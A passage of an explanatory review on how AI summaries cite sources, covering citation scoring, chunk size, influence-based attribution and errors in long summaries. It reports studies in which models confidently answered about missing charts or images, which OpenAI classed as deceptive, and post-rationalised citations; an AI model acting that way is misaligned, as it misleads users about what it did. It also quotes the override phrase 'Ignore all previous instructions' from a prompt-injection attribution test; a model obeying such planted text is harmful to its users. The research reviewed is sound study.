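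One comparison of citation checkers used 12,681 statements with citations from 2023 AI search tools, which people had already labelled. About 11% of the citations gave partial support. No checker was best on all the tests, and even the best ones struggled to recognise partial support. The only language model among them was GPT-3.5, so newer models may do better. But part of the problem is that many checkers return a single number, so a middling score could mean that the passage supports half of the sentence, or that the checker is unsure whether it supports all of it.

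Splitting sentences into claims makes partial support less common, as the *WiCE* results showed. Scorers can also give partly supported sentences half credit. LongBench-Cite, a benchmark for long sources, gives them a recall of 0.5 and counts a cited passage as precise if any of it is relevant. The sentence about the council, which cites only S1, would have a recall of 0.5, a precision of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, whereas ALCE gives it 0.

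Citation scores calculated under different rules are not comparable. *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models* (2024) reports a precision of 39.5% for GPT-3.5 under ALCE's rule and 72.3% under the paper's own rule.

### More than support

A citation can fully support a sentence and still be a poor choice. Suppose one article reports the cost of the repair from the council's announcement and another mentions the figure in passing. Both support the claim, so a test of support can't identify the better source. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *CiteEval*, argue that support alone is a poor measure of citation quality. Their method also considers the user's question, the rest of the generated text and all the passages the system retrieved, including those it didn't cite. They report that their automatic scores correlate strongly with human ratings and capture more aspects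 of citation quality than existing measures.

Scoring citations by support also gives no credit to a citation that exposes an error. S3 scored 0 in the table, but a reader needs that passage to check the claim about rust. In *Where Did That Come From?*, Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025) therefore propose linking false sentences to the source too. The link can lead to a passage that contradicts the sentence, a near match, or the place where a reader would expect the information.

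Two experts sorted the unfaithful sentences in 45 summaries of interviews and meetings by the kind of passage available:

- 11% had a passage that contradicted them.
- 36% had a near match. For example, the summary might say that the mayor announced a climate plan when the source says that the prime minister did.
- 36% had only a place where the information would belong.
- 17% had no relevant passage.

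These links can also help a model correct a false sentence. Llama 3.1 8B fully corrected 15% of 20 false sentences when it had the whole source, and 65% when it had only the passages that people had linked to them. Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse with only the passages, correcting 30% compared with 45% when it had the whole source.

### Longer passages score better

Guan's tests of CAMS showed that short citations save the reader time. But *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models cite less accurately when they have to cite single sentences.

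Wang and colleagues divided each source into numbered chunks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences. Whatever the chunk size, a model received the whole source and a question, then wrote an answer that cited chunks by number. They tested two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion. Three of the four datasets were for question answering, and the fourth was for summarizing government reports. The average source was between 4,600 and 17,500 words long, depending on the dataset.

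A citation to a 16-sentence chunk provides far more text than a citation to a single sentence, so comparing the two directly would give large chunks an unfair advantage. Wang and colleagues therefore grouped the models' statements by the total number of sentences they cited, and compared chunk sizes only within each group. For example, they compared statements that cited two chunks of eight sentences with statements that cited eight chunks of two.

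The table shows how much higher citation F1 was with the best chunk size than with the smallest one tested. The best size, in sentences, is in brackets.

| Sentences cited per statement | Smallest chunk | Llama 8B | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama 70B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–7 | 1 sentence | +22% (4) | +29% (4) | +35% (4) | +48% (4) |
| 8–15 | 1 sentence | +67% (4) | +52% (8) | +80% (8) | +52% (8) |
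| 16–31 | 2 sentences | +2% (8) | +34% (16) | +70% (4) | +97% (8) |
| 32–63 | 4 sentences | +42% (16) | +39% (8) | +39% (32) | +5% (16) |

The smallest chunks were never the best, and the best size was four or eight sentences in 12 of the 16 comparisons. The best size improved on the smallest by 2% to 97%, with a median of 40%. Wang and colleagues present this as the penalty for citing single sentences, but the 2% and the 97% both come from comparisons whose smallest chunks were two sentences long. In the eight comparisons that started with single sentences, the improvement ranged from 22% to 80%, with a median of about 50%.

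The table also leaves out statements that cite only two or three sentences, which were common. When Llama 70B had to cite single sentences, it cited two or three of them for 1,253 statements, four to seven for 379, and eight to fifteen for 339. For statements with two or three cited sentences, a chunk size of two worked best, but it improved F1 by only 16%. Citing single sentences therefore probably lowers F1 less for a typical statement than the median suggests.

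Chunk size had little effect on whether the answers were correct. Moving each model from single sentences to its best overall chunk size changed correctness by −2.3% to +4.4%.

Chunk size did affect which model looked best. Among statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, GPT-OSS 120B ranked last of the four models with two-sentence chunks and first with 16-sentence chunks. Llama 8B fell from second place to last. Benchmarks that use different chunk sizes may therefore rank the same models differently.

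### Why small chunks score badly

Wang and colleagues suggest that models can find the right part of a source but often miss the exact sentence. A larger chunk can include the right sentence even when the model picks one nearby. A single sentence may also be too little to support a claim. In one of their examples, the model cited a sentence that named Alberic III but not the following sentences, which described the relationship in question. However, very large chunks contain irrelevant text that may distract the model.

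Part of the effect comes from the scoring rule, which counts a chunk as precise if any of it is relevant. Suppose only one of eight consecutive sentences supports a claim. A model that cites all eight separately gets a precision of 1/8 and an F1 of 0.22. A model that cites them as one chunk gets 1 on both, even though the reader must read the same eight sentences.

Wang and colleagues reply that the way the text is divided can't inflate recall, because the judge assesses all the cited text together. Recall peaked below the largest possible chunk size in 15 of the 16 comparisons, which is good evidence that chunks can be too large but weaker evidence that they can be too small. Better evidence that they can be too small is that recall peaked at eight-sentence chunks for the two largest models on statements citing 16 to 31 sentences. But precision seems to account for much of the improvement.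 In the same group, GPT-OSS 120B's precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence chunks to 0.85 with 16-sentence chunks.

The evidence that medium-sized chunks are best is also weaker than the evidence that the smallest are worst. A chunk can't be larger than the total number of sentences a statement cites, so a statement that cites seven sentences can't cite a chunk of eight. In nine of the 16 comparisons, the best size was the largest one possible, so an even larger chunk might have done better.

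For the summaries of government reports, Llama 70B's F1 rose steadily from 0.65 with two-sentence chunks to 0.90 with 16-sentence chunks, again the largest size possible in that group. On questions that required combining facts from different places, F1 peaked with four-sentence chunks. Wang and colleagues think this is because claims in a summary tend to draw on long continuous passages, while the questions depend on separate facts. Using half of the questions to choose one chunk size for each dataset improved F1 on the other half by 16% to 30% over single sentences.

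An automatic judge produced all these scores. Its F1 scores exactly matched those of human annotators on 81% of 200 statements, but the correlation was weaker for large chunks (0.65) than for small ones (0.82). All four models tested were open, and they were smaller and older than the leading models of 2026. They also wrote the answers and citations together, so the experiment can't show whether small chunks disrupt a model's reasoning or only its citing.

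### What helps a reader

Wang and colleagues point out that when models cited 8 to 15 single sentences for a statement, only 30% to 39% of those sentences were relevant. A reader would have to find about nine fragments scattered through the source and discard most of them. When the researchers annotated citations themselves, they often had to read beyond chunks of one or two sentences, while in chunks of 16 or more sentences they had to search for the relevant part. They didn't measure how long readers took to check the citations.

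Ernst and colleagues timed four research students as they judged whether 76 summary sentences were faithful to transcripts of interviews and meetings. In one condition, the students had only the transcript and a keyword search. In the other, they could also click on a summary sentence to highlight the transcript sentences linked to it.

| Highlights made by | Time per sentence without highlights | Time with highlights | Balanced accuracy without | Balanced accuracy with |
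|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 108 s | 76 s | 77.9% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 118 s | 86 s | 77% | 68% |

Human-made highlights reduced checking time by 30%. Accuracy improved slightly, but with so few sentences, that could easily be chance. The highlights were also better than a real tool could be expected to produce, because the people who made them had seen an explanation of each error.

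The test with Gemini's highlights was smaller, with 14 documents and two annotators. Checking was again faster, but accuracy fell by nine points. The annotators said the highlights were less focused and often ran over several paragraphs, which made them harder to follow. Even so, automatic checkers often did better with Gemini's selections. When the source was one of ten documents, Claude 3.5 Haiku's balanced accuracy rose from 63% with all the text to 73% with only the sentences Gemini had picked.

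In *Where did you get that?*, Conroy and colleagues (2025) studied citations for analysts, who can't report anything without knowing its source. They did the work in 2023, using GPT-3.5. A program matched sentences in finished summaries to sentences in the source, and three analysts judged the matches. Three source sentences supported a summary sentence better than one did, since a summary sentence can combine several facts. But the lower-ranked matches were sometimes only loosely related to the summary sentence.

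Some matches seemed to refute a correct summary, often because they described a different time. In the bridge example, this could happen if the program cited a January article that gave an earlier cost estimate. The reader would see a contradiction, but the mistake would be in the citation.

B and colleagues also found that it was easier to find citations for summaries when GPT-3.5 paraphrased sentences already extracted from the source instead of summarising the full text. On one set of news articles, a cited sentence refuted the summary in 5.6% of judgments for the paraphrased extracts and 13.3% for the ordinary summaries. This comparison favoured the extracts, because the program chose its three sentences from an extract of only about five, so the analysts saw more than half of the text that the model had paraphrased.

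More rewriting seems to make checking slower. B and colleagues cite a study by Worledge and colleagues that compared systems ranging from search engines, which quote their sources, to language models, which write freely. Users rated answers from the systems that wrote more freely as up to 200% more useful, but took up to three times as long to verify the cited information.

### Do citations make people trust wrong statements?

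The drop in accuracy with Gemini's highlights shows that poor citations can mislead people who are actively checking a summary. They may have accepted more false sentences, rejected more true ones, or both, since either error lowers balanced accuracy.

Citations could also make errors easier to notice. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that analyses website data. Its code correctly calculates that sessions were 1,844 times higher in the United States than in Colombia, but the chatbot writes "over 2,000 times higher". If the citation highlights the calculated number, the mismatch is easy to see. The paper's hypothesis is that people who see such citations will rate wrong statements as less accurate than people who don't. This seems plausible when the cited text clearly conflicts with the statement, but less likely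 when the text is on the right topic and doesn't mention the invented detail, as with S3 and the 1932 date.

General scepticism may not protect readers. *First Impressions* (2026) studied people who saw AI summaries alongside user reviews. Most said they trusted the reviews more, but the AI summary was more influential about twice as often as people ranked it so. It often influenced even people who had marked it as unhelpful. The study looked at summaries in general, not citations, but it suggests that the trust readers report is a poor guide to what they rely on.

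### Checking a summary from memory

Someone who attended a meeting or read a report might check its summary from memory instead of following the citations. This can fail because a wrong summary can change what people remember. In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) showed participants a video of a car hitting a pedestrian, later gave them an accurate or misleading AI-generated summary, and then tested their recognition of the original event. Those who read a misleading summary were significantly less likely to remember the event correctly.

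Sun Media (2026), a Taiwanese news service, reports 83.6% accuracy after an accurate summary and 44.8% after a misleading one, with the summary given 24 to 48 hours after the video. It also reports that telling participants that AI had written the summary made no difference.

The researchers also had two consumer AI systems summarise the 25-second clip and a nearly identical one. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 19 of the 20 summaries didn't mention that the car hit the pedestrian. That figure reflects how well the systems understood video, so it doesn't show how often they leave out a document's main point.

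The effect on memory may also differ when the source is a text. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) studied a closer case in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*. They had 432 people read an accurate written account of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report. In a conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026), they report that errors in the AI-generated report could distort people's memory of the incident. Asking people to actively review the report gave only partial protection.

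Not every experiment has found a clear effect from reading a summary. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* describes one where people who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than others, but the difference could have been due to chance. The increase was largest among people who had talked with a misleading chatbot.

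## Did the model take the detail from the source or from memory?

A passage can support a claim even if the model didn't take the claim from it. If a model's training data included news of the bridge repair, the model could write "The council approved a bridge repair in March" from memory and then cite S1. The citation would be correct, and the sentence would look just like one taken from the article.

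A model is most likely to take details from memory when it summarises famous books and events, and it may remember a different version. In the 1818 edition of *Frankenstein*, Elizabeth is Victor's cousin. In the 1831 edition, his parents adopt her from a poor family. A model summarising the 1818 text could write that the family adopted her, and cite the passage in which she joins the household. A reader who only glances at the passage could miss the error, because the person and event match.

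### Support and influence

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates two things that researchers call attribution. Corroborative attribution finds a text that supports a statement, which is what the usual citation scores measure. Contributive attribution finds a text that influenced the model to write the statement.

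Corroboration doesn't depend on which model wrote the statement. If two models write that the repair costs £2.4 million, S2 supports both statements, even though one model may have taken the figure from S2 and the other from memory.

Worledge and colleagues define influence only for training data. By their definition, a training document contributed to an answer if a model trained without it would have behaved differently. In one version, the answer's meaning has to change. Suppose a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If it would have answered "at least 3,000 kilometres" had it been trained without a certain document, that document contributed. An answer of "3,475,000 metres" wouldn't count as a change, because the meaning is the same.

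Retraining a large model to test the influence of each training document is impractical. Testing the influence of a supplied source is much easier, because a researcher only has to rerun the same model with part of the source removed.

### Removing passages

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, do this for single sentences of a source. If a sentence led the model to write a statement, removing it should make the statement less likely. Their method has four steps:

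1. Remove a random set of sentences from the source, giving each a 50% chance of going.
2. Compute the probability *p* that the model would now write the same statement.
3. Repeat with other random sets, and convert each *p* to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). This quantity has no upper or lower limit, which makes it easier to predict with a straight-line formula.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the result from which sentences were present. Each sentence's weight is its score.

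Here is how four runs might look for "The repair costs £2.4 million", with invented probabilities:

| Sentences kept | Probability of the statement | log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) |
|---|---|---|
| S1, S2, S5 | 0.20 | −1.4 |
| S1, S3, S5 | 0.0001 | −9.2 |
| S2, S3, S4 | 0.20 | −1.4 |
| S3, S4 | 0.0001 | −9.2 |

Only the presence of S2 explains the pattern, so S2 gets a weight of about 7.8 and the others get roughly zero. The probability of the 1932 date should hardly change whichever sentences are missing, so all the weights would be near zero, which suggests that the date came from memory.

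A statement usually depends on only a few sentences in the source, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues use Lasso, a form of regression that sets most weights to zero. This lets them use few runs. In one example, 32 were enough for a source of 98 sentences.

Random removal also works when sources repeat a detail. If two articles give the cost, removing only one changes little, because the model can still get the figure from the other. Random removal sometimes takes out both, so both articles get some weight.

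The method finds the passages that influenced a statement, whether or not they support it. For example, it would probably give S3 a high weight for "Engineers found rust in all six piers", because the model wrote that statement after misreading S3.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on question answering and on summaries of CNN and *Daily Mail* articles, using two small open models. Removing the top-scoring sentences lowered a statement's probability at least as much as removing the sentences other methods picked. One of those methods used the model's attention weights, which measure how strongly each word draws on earlier ones. It did nearly as well on Llama 3 8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini.

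The test with planted instructions, such as "Ignore all previous instructions", was the most convincing because the researchers knew what had caused the output. ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential part of the source more than 95% of the time.

Scores for ordinary summaries are harder to interpret. If a fact is in both the source and the model's memory, removing the passage may change little, so a low score doesn't prove that the model ignored the source. The score can also be low because the summary's earlier sentences stay in place during the test. If one of them has already given the cost, the model can repeat it without S2. A high score can mislead too, because the method measures the probability of the exact wording. That probability may fall when the passage is removed even if the model remembered the fact and copied only the phrasing.

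### Training on the removal test

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use the same idea to improve a model's citations. For a statement *r*, a source *C* and a set of cited sentences *E*, they compute two quantities:

- Drop = log *p*(*r* | *C*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)
- Hold = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C*)

The drop is large if the model needs the cited sentences to write the statement. The hold is close to zero or positive if they are enough on their own. Adding the two gives the reward:

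Reward = log *p*(*r* | *E*) − log *p*(*r* | *C* without *E*)

The table compares a local fact with a famous one, again with invented probabilities.

| Statement | Whole source | Without cited sentence | Cited sentence only | Drop | Hold | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The repair costs £2.4 million | 0.20 | 0.0001 | 0.15 | 7.6 | −0.3 | 7.3 |
| Paris hosted the 2024 Olympics | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.2 |

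For each statement, the model proposed ten citations and a program kept the one with the highest reward. Chuang and colleagues then trained the model to prefer these citations to its original ones. The selected citations tended to be slightly longer, so the researchers corrected for length. Without this correction, the model learned to cite far more text (153 tokens on average, up from 84), and its citations got worse.

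With the correction, training raised average citation F1 on LongBench-Cite from 73.8 to 77.9. Picking the best of ten citations from the trained model raised it to 79.1. For summaries of government reports, F1 rose from 84.5 to about 89.

GPT-4o produced these scores by judging whether the cited sentences supported each statement. They show that sentences that strongly influence a statement usually support it too, but they don't measure how often the model wrote from memory. The program also keeps the best available citation no matter how small its reward, so the sentence about Paris would still get one.

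### Changing a fact

If a researcher removes S2, the model may fill the gap from memory. Changing S2 instead makes the source conflict with anything the model remembers of the original detail. If the researcher changes the cost to £3.7 million and the summary still gives £2.4 million, the model didn't get its figure from the edited article.

The researcher has to change every mention of the fact in the source, and the new version should be believable. If the source places the 2024 Olympics on Mars, as in the example from Bang and colleagues, the model might correct the error. The test would then show how the model handles absurd sources rather than where it gets ordinary details.

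*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) includes this test in its account of a good citation. If someone alters the relevant fact in a cited document, the model should change its statement or rely on something else, such as another document or its memory. The paper calls a citation "faithful" if the document was supplied to the model, supports the statement and helped to cause it. This differs from the faithfulness of a summary.

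Post-rationalisation means answering from memory and then looking for a document that seems to fit. For example, a model that learned Germany's capital in training might answer "Berlin" and cite a document that only praises Berlin's nightlife.

### Planting a phrase

Wallat and colleagues ran a different test from the altered-fact one, checking whether a model would cite a document just because it contained the right words. They used Command R+, which the company Cohere had trained to answer questions from supplied documents. They gave it real search questions, with five Wikipedia passages for each.

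The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document. They then asked the question again and checked whether the model cited that document for the phrase.

| Document with the planted phrase | Questions tested | Model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| A random document, added to the other five | 1,344 | 12% |
| A relevant document that the model hadn't cited | 702 | 57% |
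| A document that the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The new answer repeated the old phrase in 63% to 70% of cases, and the percentages in the last column seem to count only those cases.

The model cited 57% of one kind of doctored document, which Wallat and colleagues report as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful. The share of the model's ordinary citations that are post-rationalised could be much lower or higher.

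The result also doesn't show that the answers came from memory. The original passage was still in the prompt, so the model could have read the answer there and added a careless second citation. This is plausible because Cohere's prompt has the model write an answer without citations before writing one with them. Word matching can't fully explain the result either, because the model cited relevant documents more often than random ones.

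The experiment is good evidence that one model from 2024 often cited documents that merely mentioned the right words. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that other models and data need testing, and that adding a document might itself change where the model gets its answer.

### Withholding the source

A more direct test is to give the model no source and see what it writes. Rashkin and colleagues did this with T5 models that were given only a conversation. About 15% of the smaller model's answers were understandable and supported by a passage it had not been given, compared with 87% for the version that was given the passage.

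Memory may not explain all of the 15%, since the earlier conversation could have revealed some answers. But these models were small and old, so a current model would probably get more answers right from memory. The same control would be useful for summaries. If a model is given only a book's title and author, the share of its claims that the book supports gives a baseline for judging summaries written with the full text.

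A model without its source should say that the source is missing. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which researchers removed every chart from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. OpenAI classed 87% of the responses from its reasoning model o3 as deceptive, compared with 9% of those from GPT-5. In its launch announcement, OpenAI describes the deceptive responses as confident answers about images that didn't exist. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on requests with important content removed and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do the task.

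The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives results for two later models, with separate figures for prompts that demanded a strict format, such as "Only output an integer".

| Prompts about missing charts | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict output format | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient output format | 34.1% | 54% |

OpenAI says GPT-5.2 put the formatting instruction ahead of admitting that it couldn't answer. This explains only part of the increase, because the rate also rose with lenient formats. The same problem could affect automated summaries. If a program requires exactly five bullet points and the document fails to upload, the model can't report the failure without breaking the required format.

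*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, with questions about missing images in 20 categories. Leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of these images more than 60% of the time on average. With the extra instructions common in benchmark tests, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The invented details included car number plates and medical diagnoses.

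Many of the answers were also correct. On six standard benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy without the images. Some of this accuracy is luck, because guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. But Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading image models and outscored radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. A correct answer with a detailed description of an X-ray is therefore weak evidence that the model used one.

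GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they left the question unchanged, so a test of a summariser should remove only the document and leave the request as it is. All of these tests used images, so the rates for missing documents may differ.

### Using a source newer than the model

Researchers can also choose a source published after the model's training data ends. The model can't have memorised it, provided it also has no access to web search. This would remove a doubt about Guan's results for CAMS, since Claude may have seen those news articles in training.

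If a source is newer than the model's training data, the model can't have memorized it, but it can still add details from other knowledge. It could take the 1932 date from an older page about the same bridge, or guess that a repair will close a bridge for several weeks. Asadi and colleagues built their X-ray guesser from a model released a year before the benchmark, so it was unlikely to have seen the questions in its original training. It still learned to answer them from patterns in the wording.

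### Does the reader need to know?

Whether the model took a detail from the source or from memory arguably doesn't matter to someone who only needs a supported claim. If S2 gives the cost as £2.4 million, the claim is supported however the model came to write it. Worledge and colleagues similarly list fact-checking as needing only corroboration.

The reply is right about claims that the reader has properly checked. The *Frankenstein* error doesn't refute it, because anyone who read the cited passage carefully would see that Elizabeth is a cousin.

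But few readers check every claim, and knowing where one detail came from helps predict whether the next is supported. In the experiment by Rashkin and colleagues, a supported answer was equally good whether or not the model had seen the passage. But a reader who then trusted the next answer would have been right about 87% of the time with the model that had seen the passage, and about 15% with the model that hadn't.

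Checking more claims can make up for not knowing where they came from, but only if the reader picks them at random. A reader who checks the best-known scenes of a novel is testing the parts that a model is most likely to get right from memory, and the details of a minor chapter may be much less reliable.

Knowing where a detail came from might also help with checking it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues had Llama 3 8B judge whether its own answers to questions were correct. It did better when it saw only the passages that had most influenced an answer than when it saw the whole source. This may be just because it had less text to read. In the study by Ernst and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku also judged summaries better when it saw only selected sentences, which Gemini had chosen for relevance rather than influence.

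Where a detail came from matters most to people who will use the same system again on a source that changes. Worledge and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who uses a model to draft a rental contract. The lawyer needs local law to support the contract, but may also want to know whether the model borrowed clauses from another state. Similarly, a model that summarises a law from memory may be right until the legislature amends the law. It may then keep describing the old version, even when given the new text.

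## What goes wrong when the source or the summary is long?

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. In 2023, the standard version of GPT-4 could hold about 8,000 tokens, far less than a novel. Many newer models can read a whole book in one pass, but a large enough collection of documents still won't fit. Developers often summarise such sources in stages.

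### How an early error reaches the final text

*BooookScore* (Chang, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) describes how a model can summarise a book in chunks. A program first splits the book into chunks of a fixed size. The books in the paper averaged 190,000 tokens, which makes roughly 47 chunks of 4,096 tokens. The model summarises each chunk separately, so it summarises a late chapter without access to the earlier ones. It then merges the summaries in groups, and repeats this until one summary of the whole book remains.

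Suppose the council's inspection report on the bridge is long enough to need four chunks. The model writes four part-summaries, merges them in pairs, and merges the two results into a final summary. The detail about rust might change like this:

| Level | Text |
|---|---|
| Source, chunk 3 | Engineers found rust in two of the bridge's six piers |
| Part-summary 3 | Engineers inspected the six piers and found rust |
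| Merged summary of parts 3 and 4 | Engineers found rust in all six piers |
| Final summary | The bridge needs repair because of rust in all six piers |

Part-summary 3 is true, but it leaves out how many piers had rust, and the model guesses wrong when it merges. The model can't correct the mistake in the last step because it has only the two merged summaries. To correct it, the model would need to see chunk 3 again, which happens only if the system adds source text during merging.

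Summarizing a long source in stages gives the model more chances to distort a detail. If each stage distorts 3% of the details it passes on, and nothing corrects them later, about 9% are wrong after three stages (1 − 0.97³). Working in stages can still be worthwhile if the model makes fewer mistakes on short texts than on a long one.

Chang and colleagues compared merging with incremental updating, in which the model reads the chunks in order and revises a running summary. The model keeps some knowledge of earlier chapters this way, but must repeatedly decide what to add, keep and cut. Four annotators marked anything confusing in GPT-4's summaries of 100 recently published books, and found 840 problems in the incremental summaries and 353 in the merged ones. Merging produced fewer problems of every type except inconsistencies, which occurred about once per 100 sentences with both methods.

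The annotators saw only the summaries, so the study measured coherence, not faithfulness. "Rust in all six piers" would pass because it isn't confusing. Chang and colleagues did notice some unsupported details in summaries of Janika Oza's novel *A History of Burning*. Claude 2 named the wrong woman as the mother of a character called Hari, and GPT-4 got his parentage right in one place and wrong in another.

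### Readers who already knew the book

Checking a book summary against its source normally means reading the book, which takes a long time. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) avoided most of this reading by hiring 14 people who had already read novels published in 2023 or 2024. The novels were also so recent that the models were unlikely to have memorized them.

Five models each summarised 26 books, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. For each claim, someone who had read the book gave a verdict and a reason, and quoted evidence where possible. Readers received $200 per book and took about 11 hours to check its five summaries, or five to six minutes per claim. The whole study cost $5,200, about $40 per summary, which did not include any pay for reading the books.

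| Model | Chunk size (tokens) | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful | Could not verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 90.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78.2% | 16.0% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 77.6% | 12.1% | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 71.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 68.7% | 17.2% | 11.5% | 2.7% |

These are historical rates. Claude's rates also exclude two books for which it refused to merge the part-summaries. Claude could read most of the books in a single chunk, which may have helped, but GPT-4 Turbo did no better with 100,000-token chunks than GPT-4 did with 2,048-token chunks.

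Larger chunks seem to have helped models keep events in order. Readers complained about chronology in 33% of Claude's summaries and 36% of GPT-4 Turbo's, compared with 46% to 62% for the three models with small chunks. Some other errors came from the books' back matter, such as author biographies and dedications. Most of the models sometimes mistook names in these pages for characters, or invented a story around them.

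Only five summaries in the study were entirely faithful. Even when most claims are faithful, a long summary is likely to contain at least one that isn't. If 91% of claims are faithful and errors are independent, a summary with 23 claims will be entirely faithful only about one time in nine.

### Errors that no single passage reveals

Kim and colleagues examined 205 of the unfaithful claims. Most were about the state of a character or relationship (39%) or about an event (32%). For 37% of them, a passage in the book directly contradicted the claim. For example, one summary said a character had a "brief affair" with a doctor, but the book says she was married to him. About half (50.2%) could be refuted only by indirect reasoning. For example, another summary said that a mother confronts the woman who sold her daughter's manuscript. No passage says that this never happens, so a reader has to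 know the rest of the plot to refute the claim.

Kim and colleagues tested how much of a book a checker needs by varying the amount of evidence it received for 723 claims from seven books. Readers had marked 69 of the claims as unfaithful.

| Evidence | Checker | F1 on faithful claims | F1 on unfaithful claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Passages the readers had quoted | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.68 | 0.26 |
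| Five passages from a keyword search | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.78 | 0.25 |
| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.93 | 0.39 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The keyword search was only slightly better at finding unfaithful claims than flagging every claim, which would have given an F1 of 0.17 on the unfaithful ones. Even the passages that human readers had chosen worked much worse than the whole book. Those quotations were often short and hard to understand out of context.

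Some claims can't be checked against any single passage. One summary called a largely linear novel "non-linear", and refuting that requires knowing the order of events in the whole story. A reader who had to find evidence for claims about writing style said that an accurate citation "would be the whole book". A system that must cite a passage for every sentence will therefore have trouble citing evidence for sentences about themes, style or structure.

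Newer models still have trouble checking a summary's claims about time and cause. *LongNovel* (2026) tested whether models could find errors in summaries of novels. It counted an error as found only if the model identified the same mistake as the reference answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 79% of the errors about events and GPT-5.2 found 83% of those about numbers, but errors about time and cause were generally the hardest for every model. Most models also did better when the prompt put the summary after the novel instead of before it.

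Newer summarisers are still less faithful to the source than people are. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), annotators compared human-written summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets, some with extremely long documents. On a five-point scale, the human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness. GPT-5.4 and Claude scored higher than the human writers for coherence, so a reader without the source might well prefer the less faithful summary.

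### The end of a long summary

A long summary can also go wrong when the source fits easily in the context window. Yang and colleagues had four small models summarize sources of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The longest summaries were 1,600 to 2,000 words long. The researchers split each summary into five equal parts and scored the claims in each part with an entailment model.

| Model (8,000-token Wikipedia sources) | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth |
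|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The numbers are average entailment scores, so 0.61 doesn't mean that 61% of the claims were supported. The last fifth of Llama's summaries scored lowest, or tied for lowest, at all eight source lengths. It also scored lowest in summaries of scientific papers, medical papers and government reports.

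Mistral was only a partial exception. Its first fifth scored lowest or tied for lowest at six of the eight lengths, but its last fifth did at 5,000 and 8,000 tokens.

Yang and colleagues suggest that as a summary grows, the model pays more attention to its own earlier text and less to the source. If the model has already written that all six piers have rust, it may base its conclusion on that instead of the article. They measured attention weights and found that in Llama's summaries, the final sentence had nearly four times the weight of the first or middle one, while in Mistral's all three had similar weights. This fits the explanation, but it is a correlation across very few models, and they didn't test whether changing a model's attention changes its errors.

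The scoring method may account for some of the decline, because it gives low scores to correct claims that combine several passages. This may affect closing sentences most, because they often generalise about the whole document. As a control, Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news articles. The scores dipped in the middle but recovered at the end, so not every summary scores worse towards its end. But news highlights are bullet points and rarely have a concluding paragraph, so they show little about how the method scores conclusions.

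Summarising in chunks partly fixed the problem. The table shows four remedies for Llama's summaries of 7,000-token sources. The drop is the average score of the first four fifths minus the score of the last fifth.

| Method | Average score | Last fifth | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unchanged | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.10 |
| Summarise chunks, then merge | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.02 |
| Attend to only part of the text at each step | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.07 |
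| Use a version trained to write long texts | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.07 |
| Favour words that depend on the source | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.16 |

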